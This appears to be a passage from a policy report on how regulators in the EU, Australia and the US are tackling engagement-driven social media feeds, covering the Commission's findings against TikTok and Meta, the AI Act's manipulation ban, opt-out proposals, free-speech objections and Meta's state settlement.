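According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. The Commission makes the same complaint about minors' use at night in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). In both cases, it thinks the companies' time-management tools are too easy to dismiss.

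The November finding deals most directly with ranking. It concerns "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches a few videos about sadness or body image gets a long series of similar ones. Officials told Martin that psychologists, psychiatrists and system-design specialists had helped them study about 20,000 videos. The officials chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as the "what I eat in a day" trend. One such video may be harmless, but officials think hundreds in a row can damage mental wellbeing.

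TikTok had already rejected the February finding outright. It called the Commission's November statements "fundamentally inaccurate", according to AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026), and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control". The Commission says pressing "not interested" may not be enough, because the system gives more weight to viewing time. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them, which also prevents outsiders from checking this claim. In the audit by Kaplan and colleagues, the button worked quite well at first, but the subject returned to some accounts' feeds once they started watching it again.

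TikTok's own risk assessment gives the Commission some support. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that TikTok tries to avoid recommending a run of videos on themes that could become a problem when repeated. TikTok rates the remaining risk as "Medium", partly because of how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the limit on repetition applies to videos that don't break the rules, so, as Isola points out, the number of removals doesn't measure whether someone still gets a fifth video on the same theme.

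If TikTok stopped using viewing time, it would lose most of what it now learns about people who rarely press a button. Rabbit holes might persist, because liking weight-loss videos would still bring more of them. TikTok could test this by ignoring viewing time for a random group of users, counting how many similar videos they get in a row and asking them whether their feeds have improved.

In September the Commission also proposed the KIDS Act, which would bar platforms from choosing what to show children based on engagement alone. A planned Digital Fairness Act may require companies to give people of all ages effective controls for turning off autoplay and infinite scroll.

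### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

A ban in the EU's AI Act seems to fit Russell's argument closely. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

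A recommender system trained on viewing records would almost certainly count as AI under the Act, but each of the other conditions is difficult to prove. The distortion can be the system's objective or merely its effect, so nobody at the company needs to have intended it. But the technique must still be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive, and a feed that shows more and more cruel pranks because the viewer keeps watching them may be none of these.

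The Act's requirement of significant harm is another obstacle. A year of lost sleep might qualify, because its preamble includes harms that accumulate over time, but one late night probably wouldn't. The Digital Services Act is easier to apply to feeds because the Commission only has to show that a company managed a risk badly. The Commission based all three of its findings on that law.

### Australia's proposed opt-out

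Australia has proposed giving everyone the right to opt out of algorithmic feeds. Under a plan called "my feed, my way", platforms would have to offer a feed of updates from friends, family and pages the user follows. It would also fine companies that fail to protect under-18s from harmful content. The proposal was not yet law when eNCA described it in September 2026. Since 2023, large platforms in the EU have had to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling.

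Lisa Harrison of Flinders University doubts that many Australians would use the switch. In a 2025 survey she cites of more than 6,000 people in six countries, only one in five said they would turn off personalised recommendations if they could. Actual use might be even lower, since few people change their settings. Defenders of feeds can cite this as evidence that most people want personalisation, though some may want a personalised feed that is less engagement-oriented, which an on-off switch doesn't offer.

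### Free expression

Companies and their supporters object that rules about ranking regulate speech. Meta has sued over S.B. 976, a California law that restricts personalised feeds for minors, arguing that people use its services for constitutionally protected speech on every kind of subject. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to carry and promote as expression. The Court left open whether this also applies to feeds that respond only to how users behave.

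The objection is strongest when a ranking reflects a company's own judgement, such as when it demotes posts it considers false, and weaker when the software only predicts what will keep someone watching. Companies also argue under Section 230 that the posts are other people's speech, while claiming the arrangement as their own. These positions are compatible, since an editor expresses something by choosing the poems in an anthology, but the editor is usually answerable for what the anthology contains.

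Design and content are also hard to separate, because an endless feed keeps people scrolling only if the videos interest them. The distinction works fairly well for lost sleep, which an endless supply of almost any content can cause, but much less well for harm to body image, which depends on what the videos show.

The US government has criticised European enforcement as censorship, according to PPC Land's *Brussels targets TikTok's scroll trap with landmark DSA case*. Commission officials reply that the November case isn't about removing content, and every video could indeed stay on TikTok. But someone who is grieving may want several videos about grief in a row, and a regulator that asks for fewer is making a judgement about the subject. A rule against using viewing time to select videos would avoid that judgement because it would apply equally to every subject.

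Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that the European finding against Meta has a "contestable legal basis" and makes more sense as a strategic and symbolic act. *Just One More Video…*, on the same site, is more hopeful, and argues that changing platforms' design is better than banning children from them, because a ban removes companies' incentive to improve the platforms for everyone.

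### Will any of this change feeds?

Meta can easily afford the settlement. The guaranteed instalments average about $1.17 billion a year, roughly two days of the company's 2025 revenue. Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states* reports that Florida's attorney general called the sum "peanuts".

The more serious criticism is that Meta can still rank by engagement. *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, calls the new limits an improvement but says the system behind the harm "remains substantially intact". The settlement also does not restrict infinite scroll, and it does nothing for adults.

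Calvert (2026) points out in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* that neither side gets everything it wants in a settlement. The states did get limits that a court can enforce, whereas Meta could have withdrawn its earlier voluntary features at any time. A two-hour limit that only a parent can raise should also affect far more teenagers than the opt-in break reminders did, although some will move to TikTok once they reach the limit.

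European enforcement could reach further into ranking, but it is slow. The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024. In *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), the German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie counts five preliminary findings against the company and no far-reaching consequences so far, and argues that the Commission could already intervene. The part of the case about advertising transparency did end in December 2025 with binding commitments, according to Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026).

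Arturo Béjar, the former Meta director who testified in Oakland, wants "effectiveness obligations", which would require a company's measures to produce substantially better results than its past ones. He told Bansal and Hendrix that someone independent of Meta must measure the harm young people experience. Under the settlement, the auditor can examine Meta's internal data and require a plan to correct serious weaknesses, but the auditor's other recommendations aren't binding.
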